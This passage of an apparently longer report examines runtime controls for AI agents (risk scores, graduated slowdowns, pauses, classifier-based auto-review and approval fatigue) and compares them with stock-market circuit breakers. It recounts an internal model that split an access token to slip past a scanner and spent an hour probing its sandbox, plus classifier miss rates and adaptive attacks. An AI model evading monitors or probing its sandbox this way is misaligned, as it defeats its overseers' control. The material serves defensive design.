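The size of the fall depends heavily on the test's design. Each attack was an ordinary task that was unauthorised only because of a separate record, such as an approval issued before a rejection. Most of the alternatives could not use these records, so their agents did the task, which is why attacks on undefended agents succeeded about as often as clean tasks. Wu and colleagues matched each kind of attack to one component of LoopHarness, and when they removed that component, at least 96% of those attacks succeeded.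 This shows that each component stops the attacks matched to it and that the others do not replace it.

A separate test covered tasks that the researchers had not used for tuning, with more conventional attacks in which the agent received malicious content. LoopHarness reduced attack success from 6.2% to zero, a much smaller improvement than in the other test. Both tests used one set of models and one run of each case.

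The researchers also tried 18 attack variants designed with full knowledge of the defence. The variants differed in how well they hid warning signs, how far apart the attempts were and how they reached the agent. The attacks' final success rate was 0.0% over 3,595 attempts. But against the most effective variant, the defence countered only 51% of attempts, or 39% when the agent's own model also served as the reviewer. These percentages include attempts that break the written rules, so they are not estimates of δ, the most uncertain number in the bound, which remains unmeasured.

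### What a permanent score costs after a false alarm

If a score never decays, a false alarm restricts the agent just as a real attack would. When a software fault makes an ordinary task look like resubmitted work that was already rejected, the score stays high and the agent cannot do its riskier tasks for the rest of the session.

Wu and colleagues measured this drawback with an attack that only raised the score permanently. Afterwards, 0% of LoopHarness runs completed all the tasks, compared with 100% of runs with an undefended agent. None of the LoopHarness runs triggered the forced stop that hands the problem to an operator, so work could stay blocked without anyone knowing why. A false alarm that permanently raised the score would have the same effect.

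LoopHarness stopped none of the clean runs in the tests, but the longest runs had only 20 rounds. If a false alarm happened once in 1,000 rounds, a 20-round run would have a 2% chance of one, and a 1,000-round run would have a 63% chance. The longest-running agents, for which Wu and colleagues designed the system, are therefore the most likely to get stuck.

Decay avoids this problem but can't distinguish an innocent agent from an attacker. If an attacker has to wait 110 rounds, so does an agent that set off a false alarm. Wu and colleagues conclude that the score should come down only when someone with verified authority clears it for a specific piece of work, but the version they tested doesn't include this step.

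## Graduated slowdown, pause and restart

How much disruption a false alarm causes depends on how the runtime responds. If the runtime only delays the next action by a few seconds, the trigger can misfire several times a day without much harm, but if it ends the task, one misfire can waste hours of work. A graduated slowdown starts with a minor restriction and tightens it in steps if the alarm continues.

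### The ladder of responses

The table lists the possible responses, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Response | What the agent can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Everything, a few seconds later | Slightly slower work |
| Lower rate | Everything, but fewer actions an hour | Long tasks finish late |
| Fewer permissions | Everything except the riskiest actions | Tasks that need those actions stall |
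| Read-only mode | Look things up and plan | Nothing gets changed |
| Approval of each step | Whatever a person allows | That person's time |
| Pause | Nothing until someone resumes it | Idle time, perhaps a half-finished change |
| Termination | Nothing | All work since the last saved point |

The order of restrictions depends on who is available. If nobody is available to approve each step at 3 a.m., requiring approval pauses the agent until morning. Read-only mode isn't always safe, because an agent that can read private files and open web pages can leak data by putting it in a web address.

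Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code settings that correspond to several of these steps. One limits the agent to tools the user has approved in advance, another lets it explore and plan without editing files, and a third makes it ask before most actions. People normally choose these settings, but a runtime could switch between similar ones automatically.

Slowing an agent before pausing it gives it more time to do damage. Suppose the first alarm cuts an agent to 3 deletions a minute, and the runtime pauses it if the alarm is still on five minutes later. If the agent is deleting the wrong files, it can delete 15 more than under an immediate pause. But if 19 out of every 20 alarms are false and clear within five minutes, the slowdown also avoids 19 unnecessary pauses. The extra risk is worth taking for files with a backup but not for payments, so the runtime should hold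 irreversible actions at the first alarm.

### Separate thresholds for tightening and release

A control with a single threshold can flicker on and off when the readings hover around it. Suppose the runtime slows an agent whenever it attempts 10 or more deletions a minute. The table compares this with a control that tightens at 10 but releases only at 6 or below:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
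|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted deletions | 8 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| One threshold | normal | slow | normal | slow | normal | slow | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| Two thresholds | normal | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | normal | normal |

The single threshold changes the agent's speed six times in ten minutes, compared with twice for the pair of thresholds. Engineers call the gap between the paired thresholds hysteresis. It makes the control steadier but keeps the agent slow for seven minutes instead of three. Repeated switching can also weaken the limit. If every release from the slowdown refills a token bucket with a burst allowance of 10, three releases let through up to 30 extra deletions.

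A slowdown can cause flicker even when the agent's behaviour is constant. Suppose an agent attempts 20 deletions a minute and the runtime caps it at 5. If the runtime measures completed deletions, the reading falls to 5 and the runtime lifts the cap, then the reading rises again and the runtime reimposes it. The runtime should count attempts instead, but many agents wait for each reply before they try again, so the cap reduces their attempts too. Keeping the cap in place for a minimum period, such as ten minutes, limits how often this cycle can repeat.

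A paused agent can also return to normal speed in steps, first acting only with approval for each action and then running at a low rate. A half-open circuit breaker similarly tests a service with a few calls. The runtime can lift a delay automatically, but a person should decide whether to restart an agent that was paused for suspected harm. A paused agent does nothing that the runtime could measure, so a lack of warning signs during the pause is little evidence that restarting is safe.

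### Safe stopping points

A pause can do harm. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, and the runtime pauses it after 6,000. If the website already uses the new database, 4,000 customers can't log in until the work resumes. The agent may also hold a lock on the data it is changing. If the pause leaves the lock in place, other programs that need the data have to wait, so pausing one agent can take down a whole service.

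A safe stopping point has to meet three conditions:

- The agent holds no locks or other resources that someone else needs.
- Every change is either complete or fully undone.
- A record outside the agent's control shows which actions took effect, so that a restart doesn't repeat a payment.

In the migration, the agent could move the records in batches of 100, each of which takes effect either completely or not at all, and the website could look up each customer in whichever database holds the record. To pause the agent, the runtime lets the current batch finish and refuses the next one. If the batch hasn't finished within perhaps 30 seconds, the runtime undoes it and releases any lock.

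This delay is acceptable only if finishing the step is safer than stopping halfway. An agent that is deleting the wrong files should stop at once, because that saves the files it hasn't reached. The developer of each tool should mark where it can safely stop. If the agent reported these points itself, it could claim to be in the middle of a step whenever the runtime tried to stop it. Work that can't be interrupted safely should require approval before it starts.

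During an hour's pause, a colleague may edit files the agent has already read. The model's history will still contain the old versions, so when the agent restarts, the runtime should make it reread the files before it changes anything.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. File reads and most edits inside the project skip this review, while most shell commands and network requests go through it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent gets a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

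According to Anthropic, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Users can't change these thresholds. The total count runs through the whole session and resets only when it triggers a pause. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Lifting a pause is therefore much quicker than triggering one, and a user who approves out of habit lifts it immediately.

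Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of the classifier:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | Missed 5.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls on average before reaching 20 blocks. But false alarms probably come in clusters, since according to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

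The 17% figure comes from nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Errors may be far more common in harder cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. This is a second-hand account of a test with 253 actions, so it is weak evidence for the exact rates.

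The pause limits how long an agent can keep trying, but an unauthorised action may get through first. If each attempt has a 17% chance of passing, independently of the others, an agent has a 43% chance of completing at least one unauthorised action in three attempts and an 84% chance in ten. These figures are rough because repeated attempts are rarely independent, as Wu and colleagues noted about filters.

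An unattended run usually has no user to hand control back to. Anthropic originally ended such runs at the threshold, but according to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. The agent can therefore make ten attempts in a row with nobody watching. Letting the agent continue avoids losing a night's work to false alarms, but it removes the pause when a person is least likely to notice a persistent agent.

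### Automatic pauses at OpenAI

Codex has a similar control. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. They illustrate its use within OpenAI with 10,000 actions:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
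| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped its task. The reviewer doesn't see what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

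According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex ends the current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Under the second rule, rare false alarms don't add up over a long turn, as they do under Claude Code's limit of 20 total denials. However, an agent denied once in every six reviews would never trigger that rule, but would eventually reach Claude Code's limit.

Reviewing actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one run, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access token to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two pieces and reassembled it later, so the scanner never read the whole token. In another run, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox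 and then published its results on GitHub.

OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run. If the agent seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI then reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the agent was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out.

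OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention after several weeks. It says that the monitor's first version was deliberately cautious and that staff have since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't give a detection rate or say how often the monitor paused legitimate work. Without those figures, readers can't judge how well the pause works, though the account shows that a company can run one in practice.

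### What the time gained is worth

A pause gives a person time to decide, but that person may be busy with other pauses. Suppose one reviewer can handle 30 pauses an hour. The simplest queueing model assumes that pauses arrive at random and that handling times vary randomly around two minutes. The average time from pause to decision is then:

**average time in hours = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − pauses per hour)**

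| Pauses per hour | Average time to a decision | Average number of agents paused |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 60 minutes | 29 |
| 30 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

An increase from 24 to 29 pauses an hour adds about a fifth to the workload but makes each case take six times as long. A small rise in false alarms can therefore overwhelm a reviewer who seemed to be coping. Real queues may be worse, because a shared fault can pause many agents at once. If 60 agents stop in the same minute, the last one waits about two hours.

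The harm from a delay in review depends on whether the agent has been paused or only slowed. A paused agent does no further damage unless it stopped at an unsafe point. An agent slowed to 6 deletions a minute deletes another 360 files during a one-hour wait. If the review queue is long, the runtime should therefore turn a slowdown into a pause. It can also put the riskiest cases first and group pauses with the same cause, so that one decision settles the whole group.

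Asking fewer questions helps most. In the Codex example, this reviewer would have needed 24 hours to handle all 720 requests, but only six minutes to handle the three that reached the user.

### Approval fatigue

A reviewer can also shorten the queue by approving cases without reading them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands.

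A controlled study by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

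Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Having these testers check everything auto mode allowed would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The testers had none of their own data at risk, so people working on their own projects may be more careful. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people let it run longer.

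Data from real use give weaker support for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

A pause does little good if the reviewer catches only a small share of real dangers. Suppose agents pause 24 times an hour, and one pause every four hours involves a real danger. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangers stops one about every 29 hours, and a reviewer who catches 5% stops one every 80 hours. In both cases, the agents wait an average of ten minutes for each decision.

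Other studies suggest that the prompts themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fell into both groups.

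In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules that allowed an action, forbade it or required the agent to ask permission. Agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of these when asked. Requiring an agent to ask permission therefore helps only if the person asked decides well.

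*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. A runtime that relaxes its limits after a series of approvals could therefore do so when the user is merely tired or rushed.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for a single action. After a pause, showing the user what the agent has done and plans to do next may therefore work better than asking about one command. This difference doesn't prove that users judge plans better, since they may just want to change more details in a plan.

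### Deciding when to ask

A guard that can only label actions safe or unsafe has to treat unclear actions like dangerous ones. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to choose one of three responses: execute the action, ask the user or refuse. Asking is for cases where the action isn't harmful in itself but the user's intention or the target is unclear.

The model assigns a probability to each answer. If refusing is the most likely, the action doesn't run, whatever the settings. Otherwise the guard compares the other two:

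**q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))**

The action runs if q reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. With probabilities of 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, q is 0.67. The action would run at a threshold of 0.65, but at 0.78 the model would ask a question instead. In the tests, the threshold with the lowest combined error was 0.78 for a password store and 0.38 for a customer-support system, so an operator can make the same model more cautious where mistakes do more harm.

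Chen, Hu and Wang compared the guard with other models on 1,436 actions, many of them in services it had trained on, and then on an email service it had never seen:

| Guard and test | Correct decisions | Harmless actions that led to a question | Unclear actions that ran without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY SENTRY, main test | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, main test | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
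| SAFETY SENTRY, email service | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, email service | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

The main test favours SAFETY SENTRY because it was trained on this way of labelling actions, while the other models had only a written description of it. The email results are more informative, although the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 200 actions. SAFETY SENTRY still made more correct decisions than the other models there, but it asked unnecessary questions three times as often as in the main test.

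If ten agents each take 60 harmless actions an hour, an error rate of 5.1% would send the reviewer about 30 unnecessary questions an hour, which is as many as the reviewer can handle. An error rate of 16.5% would send 99. The actual number might be lower, because the tests contained an unusually large share of difficult cases. An operator could still use the guard by first letting routine actions through automatically, as Codex does with actions inside its sandbox.

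### Letting the agent quit

An agent can also stop itself. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether permission to quit makes agents safer. The study ran 12 models through 144 scenarios with simulated tools, in which a harmless request left out something important. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. An agent without the option to quit picked the first address and sent the Bitcoin.

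Each model ran under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Allowing the agent to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Requiring it to quit in those cases raised the score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

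The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +1.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | +0.97 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | +0.33 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.04 | +0.03 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell by an average of 0.10 for the six proprietary models and rose slightly for the open ones. Claude 4 Sonnet could quit 72% of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, partly because it had scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. GPT-5 quit far fewer tasks than Claude 4 Sonnet but reached nearly the same final safety score and was much more helpful.

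All the scenarios were risky and underspecified, so the study doesn't show how often these agents would abandon ordinary work. The tested models are also old by late 2026, and one model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the tools and scored the results.

An instruction to quit takes almost no effort to add, and it can prevent a single irreversible mistake that no rate limit would stop. But it works only if the model follows it. Llama 3.1 8B quit none of the 144 tasks under instructions that required it to quit in doubtful cases, so the runtime still needs its own way to pause the agent.

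## Trading halts and other brakes on systems that react to one another

Pausing a single agent may not help when several programs react to one another, because each can be working as its owner intended. Financial markets have faced this problem for decades and have the longest record of using brakes that come on when activity becomes too intense. Two online booksellers provide a simpler example of the loop that such brakes have to control.

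### Two pricing programs and a biology book

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how two sellers on Amazon priced new copies of an out-of-print biology book by computer. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen suspects that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival, while bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a margin to buy one if somebody ordered it. Both rules make sense separately, but together they gave:

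**price after n rounds = starting price × (0.9983 × 1.270589)ⁿ ≈ starting price × 1.268ⁿ**

The price rose by about 27% a round, or more than a hundredfold in 20 rounds. It peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, presumably because somebody had noticed. Under the same rules, the price would take about 51 days to climb from $134.97 back to the peak.

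The loop's gain is the product of the two factors. When it is above 1, each round of reactions is larger than the last. If bordeebook had added only 0.1% to its rival's price, the gain would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted slowly down.

The table applies different brakes to this loop, starting from $134.97:

| Brake | Price after 51 days |
|---|---|
| None | About $25 million |
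| Each seller can change its price only once a week | About $710, and still rising |
| Reject any single rise of more than 30% | About $25 million |
| Pause once the price passes ten times its starting level | About $1,460, reached on day 10 |
| Reject any price above $500 | About $440 |

The weekly limit gives people more time to notice but leaves the gain unchanged, so the price still reaches $25 million after 51 weeks. The limit on single rises is never triggered, because no rise exceeds 27%. Only the brakes that compare the price with a fixed level stop the loop.

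A brake on one seller would have been enough, because the other reacted only to that seller's price. Throttling only some machines doesn't stop a worm, because the rest keep spreading it at full speed. The worm case is closer to a market with thousands of traders, where the others keep trading when one slows down.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the US futures regulator investigated jointly. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their official report.

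At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale by the company had taken more than five hours to reach the same number.

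The 9% target resembles a rate limit, but the selling rate it sets rises with everyone else's activity. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyers have arrived. Something like this happened when high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

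At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the futures exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and it kept selling until about 2:51 while prices were rising, so the pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return. This is only one event, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. Members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

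An alarm that compared each firm with its own past trading would have missed part of the problem. *The Flash Crash*, which examined records of individual trades, found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. It concluded that they did not cause the crash, although the official report describes how their trading added to the pressure.

Other pauses made matters worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, how much risk the firm was carrying and whether its systems could cope. Some firms returned with less generous offers, and a significant number withdrew from the market. Sell orders kept coming, and some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000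 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

The futures exchange paused buyers and sellers together, but the firms' separate pauses removed buyers and left the sell orders in place. Agents that depend on one another could fail in the same way if they are paused separately. If a company has one agent that places orders and another that cancels mistaken ones, a circuit breaker that stops only the cancelling agent lets mistaken orders accumulate.

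### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010, the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual stocks. It was triggered only after a stock's price had moved 10% within five minutes, and it then halted trading in that stock for five minutes on every US exchange, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Price bands, which replaced it from 2013, prevent the trade itself. The exchanges reject trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the past five minutes. For most of the day, the limit is 5% for the shares of large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The band blocks trades caused by mistakes or a momentary lack of buyers, while the pause lets traders move to a new price when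 the company's value has really changed.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the bands permanent. It cites a study by SEC staff that found fewer extreme, short-lived price swings under the bands than under the earlier breakers, though only with some methods of analysis. The exchanges' assessment found that the exchanges had to cancel fewer trades. The staff study compares the bands with another brake, so it can't show how the market would perform without any.

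The trial period also exposed two bad settings. When a stock opened without a trade, the exchanges sometimes calculated the band from an inaccurate price, which caused needless pauses. Pauses dropped significantly once they changed the calculation. The bands were also twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. More than 21% of all pauses and contacts with a band's edge occurred in the five minutes after the bands narrowed, so the exchanges stopped doubling the width. A runtime that tightens an agent's limits at a set time, such as when the office closes, could similarly cause many false alarms over behaviour that was acceptable a minute earlier.

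Another set of brakes stops the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% rule applies.

Earlier thresholds used index points instead of percentages, and they went out of date. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points in the Dow Jones index triggered a halt, although the index was down only 4.54%. SEC staff noted that falls of that size had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945 and found little sign that buyers had disappeared. They concluded the thresholds had to rise significantly. A cap on an agent's actions can similarly become too low when the agent takes on larger jobs.

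### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

Share prices fell sharply as US markets opened on 24 August 2015, and the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that 1,058 of the pauses affected 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are funds whose shares trade on an exchange at prices that normally follow the value of their holdings. The affected products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

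Safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange may have contributed. The exchange opens some shares by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 a.m. it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Traders could therefore buy and sell a fund before some of the shares it held had opened on their home exchange, which made the fund harder to value. This can't be the whole explanation, since a fund that tracks Nasdaq companies also had wild price swings, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time.

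The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) shows that the delayed opening also distorted the trigger for a market-wide halt. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces its main findings. The official S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York, so it fell by only 5.2%. The largest fund that tracks the index fell by 7.8%, and the value of its holdings, calculated from live trades, fell by 8%. With live prices, the index would probably have crossed the 7% threshold. The delayed opening, itself a brake, therefore probably prevented the market-wide halt by depriving the index of current prices.

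The same mistake can occur in an agent's runtime. If the runtime pauses half of a company's agents but still counts their last known activity in an average, the average may hide a speedup in the other half. A trigger should calculate the average only from agents that are still running.

The exchanges responded by changing how trading restarts. Since late 2017, a paused stock can't trade again anywhere until its home exchange holds an auction, which collects the waiting orders and sets the price at which the most shares can trade. If the orders don't match within the permitted price range, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range. The plan's participants reported steady prices after reopenings, but by 2019 they had not faced another day like 24 August.

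### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

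After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to hurry. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility and speculation. However, Chinese shares kept falling later that month without the breaker, so it was not the only cause of the decline.

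The US breaker halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Each time, the S&P 500 had fallen by 7%, and it did not reach the 13% threshold after trading resumed. The six-point gap between those thresholds, three times the gap in China, may have reduced the rush to sell. The halts did not end the decline, and on 16 March the index closed about 12% down. Other markets also stopped trading that month, and *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies nine such events in six countries.

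A trading pause can correct a price that fell because buyers were briefly absent, but not one that fell because of bad news about a pandemic. According to MIT Sloan, the finance researcher Hui Chen questioned whether the market needed so many pauses during a fundamental shock. Similarly, if a trigger keeps pausing an agent's work because the workload has really grown, more pauses will not help, and the operator should change the limit or add capacity.

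### The magnet effect

The prospect of a trading halt can make the halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. When a price approaches the threshold that triggers a halt, investors know that they may soon be unable to trade, so some trade earlier than they otherwise would. Their trades move the price closer to the threshold, which gives others more reason to do the same.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. With the breaker, volatility rose drastically as the price neared the threshold, trading activity jumped, and large falls became more likely relative to large rises. Market data supported these predictions.

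The extra volatility can make a halt much more likely. In a simplified example, suppose an index is 2% above its threshold and moves at random, with a typical movement (standard deviation) of 1% over the rest of the day. It has about a 5% chance of touching the threshold. If fear of the halt doubles the typical movement to 2%, the chance rises to about 32%, even without any news.

Circuit breakers can help or harm investors depending on why they trade, according to an earlier version of the paper's abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt harms investors when they need to trade to share risks, but it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation. An operator of agents faces a similar choice, since a pause that interrupts useful work does more harm than one that interrupts a loop.

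Two kinds of limit can also reinforce each other. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined stocks that hit their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew sixfold when the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. The study covers only a small group of stocks, so the increase may differ elsewhere.

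*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a trigger based on volatility instead of a price level, which weakened the magnet effect in the paper's model. A volatility trigger gives traders no fixed price to race towards. It also responds to how sharply a price is moving, so a slow decline on bad news would not set it off.

Nobody has shown a magnet effect among language-model agents. It would require an agent that knows a cap is near and has a reason to act first, such as a purchasing agent that expects to lose access to its ordering tool. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends withholding details of monitoring systems from agents to prevent gaming, which should also reduce any rush to act before a cap takes effect. The runtime can still give an agent a clear reason for a refusal or pause without revealing the exact number that triggered it. Tightening limits in small steps should also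 help, since an agent gains little by rushing to avoid a delay of a few seconds.

### Knight Capital and the limits it lacked

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update cost Knight Capital, a US trading firm, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed the new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, the update reactivated an old function that kept sending orders to the market even after a customer's order had been filled. Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

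That is about 1,500 orders a second and a loss of roughly $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

Exchange-level brakes were of limited use because Knight's losses came from unwanted trades in many stocks, most of which stayed within their individual price limits. The firm needed a limit on its own total position. It had one for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing enforced it automatically. A cap on the number of market orders sent for each customer order would also have worked. A cap of 1,000 for each of the 212 customer orders would have stopped the system after 212,000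 market orders, about a twentieth of the actual number.

### What US and EU trading rules require

US Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight's system failed, and the case became the SEC's first under it. The rule covers brokers with direct access to a market. Their systems must check orders before they reach the exchange and reject any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review these checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control over them, so a customer who sends orders through the broker can't raise the limits.

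The EU's RTS 6, a technical regulation for firms that trade by algorithm, has applied since 2018 and is more specific. The table pairs its main controls with possible counterparts for agents:

| Control required by RTS 6 | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Price collars, which block orders at prices outside set limits | Reject a payment that differs greatly from the invoice |
| Maximum value and volume of an order | Cap the amount of one payment or the records one command can change |
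| Maximum number of messages sent to a market | A rate limit on tool calls |
| A throttle on repeated automated executions | A budget that only a person can renew |
| A "kill" function that cancels open orders | End the run and cancel all queued calls |

The execution throttle is the closest match to a budget. It counts how often a firm has applied a trading strategy and, after a set number, disables the system until a designated staff member turns it back on. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Automatic limits remain important because even alerts that fast depend on staff who know what to do, as the mistaken repair at Knight shows.

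These rules let each firm set most of its own numerical limits, so a firm can comply with a cap that is too high to prevent serious losses. Developers who copy the list of controls would still have to choose the values.

### Brakes for economies of agents

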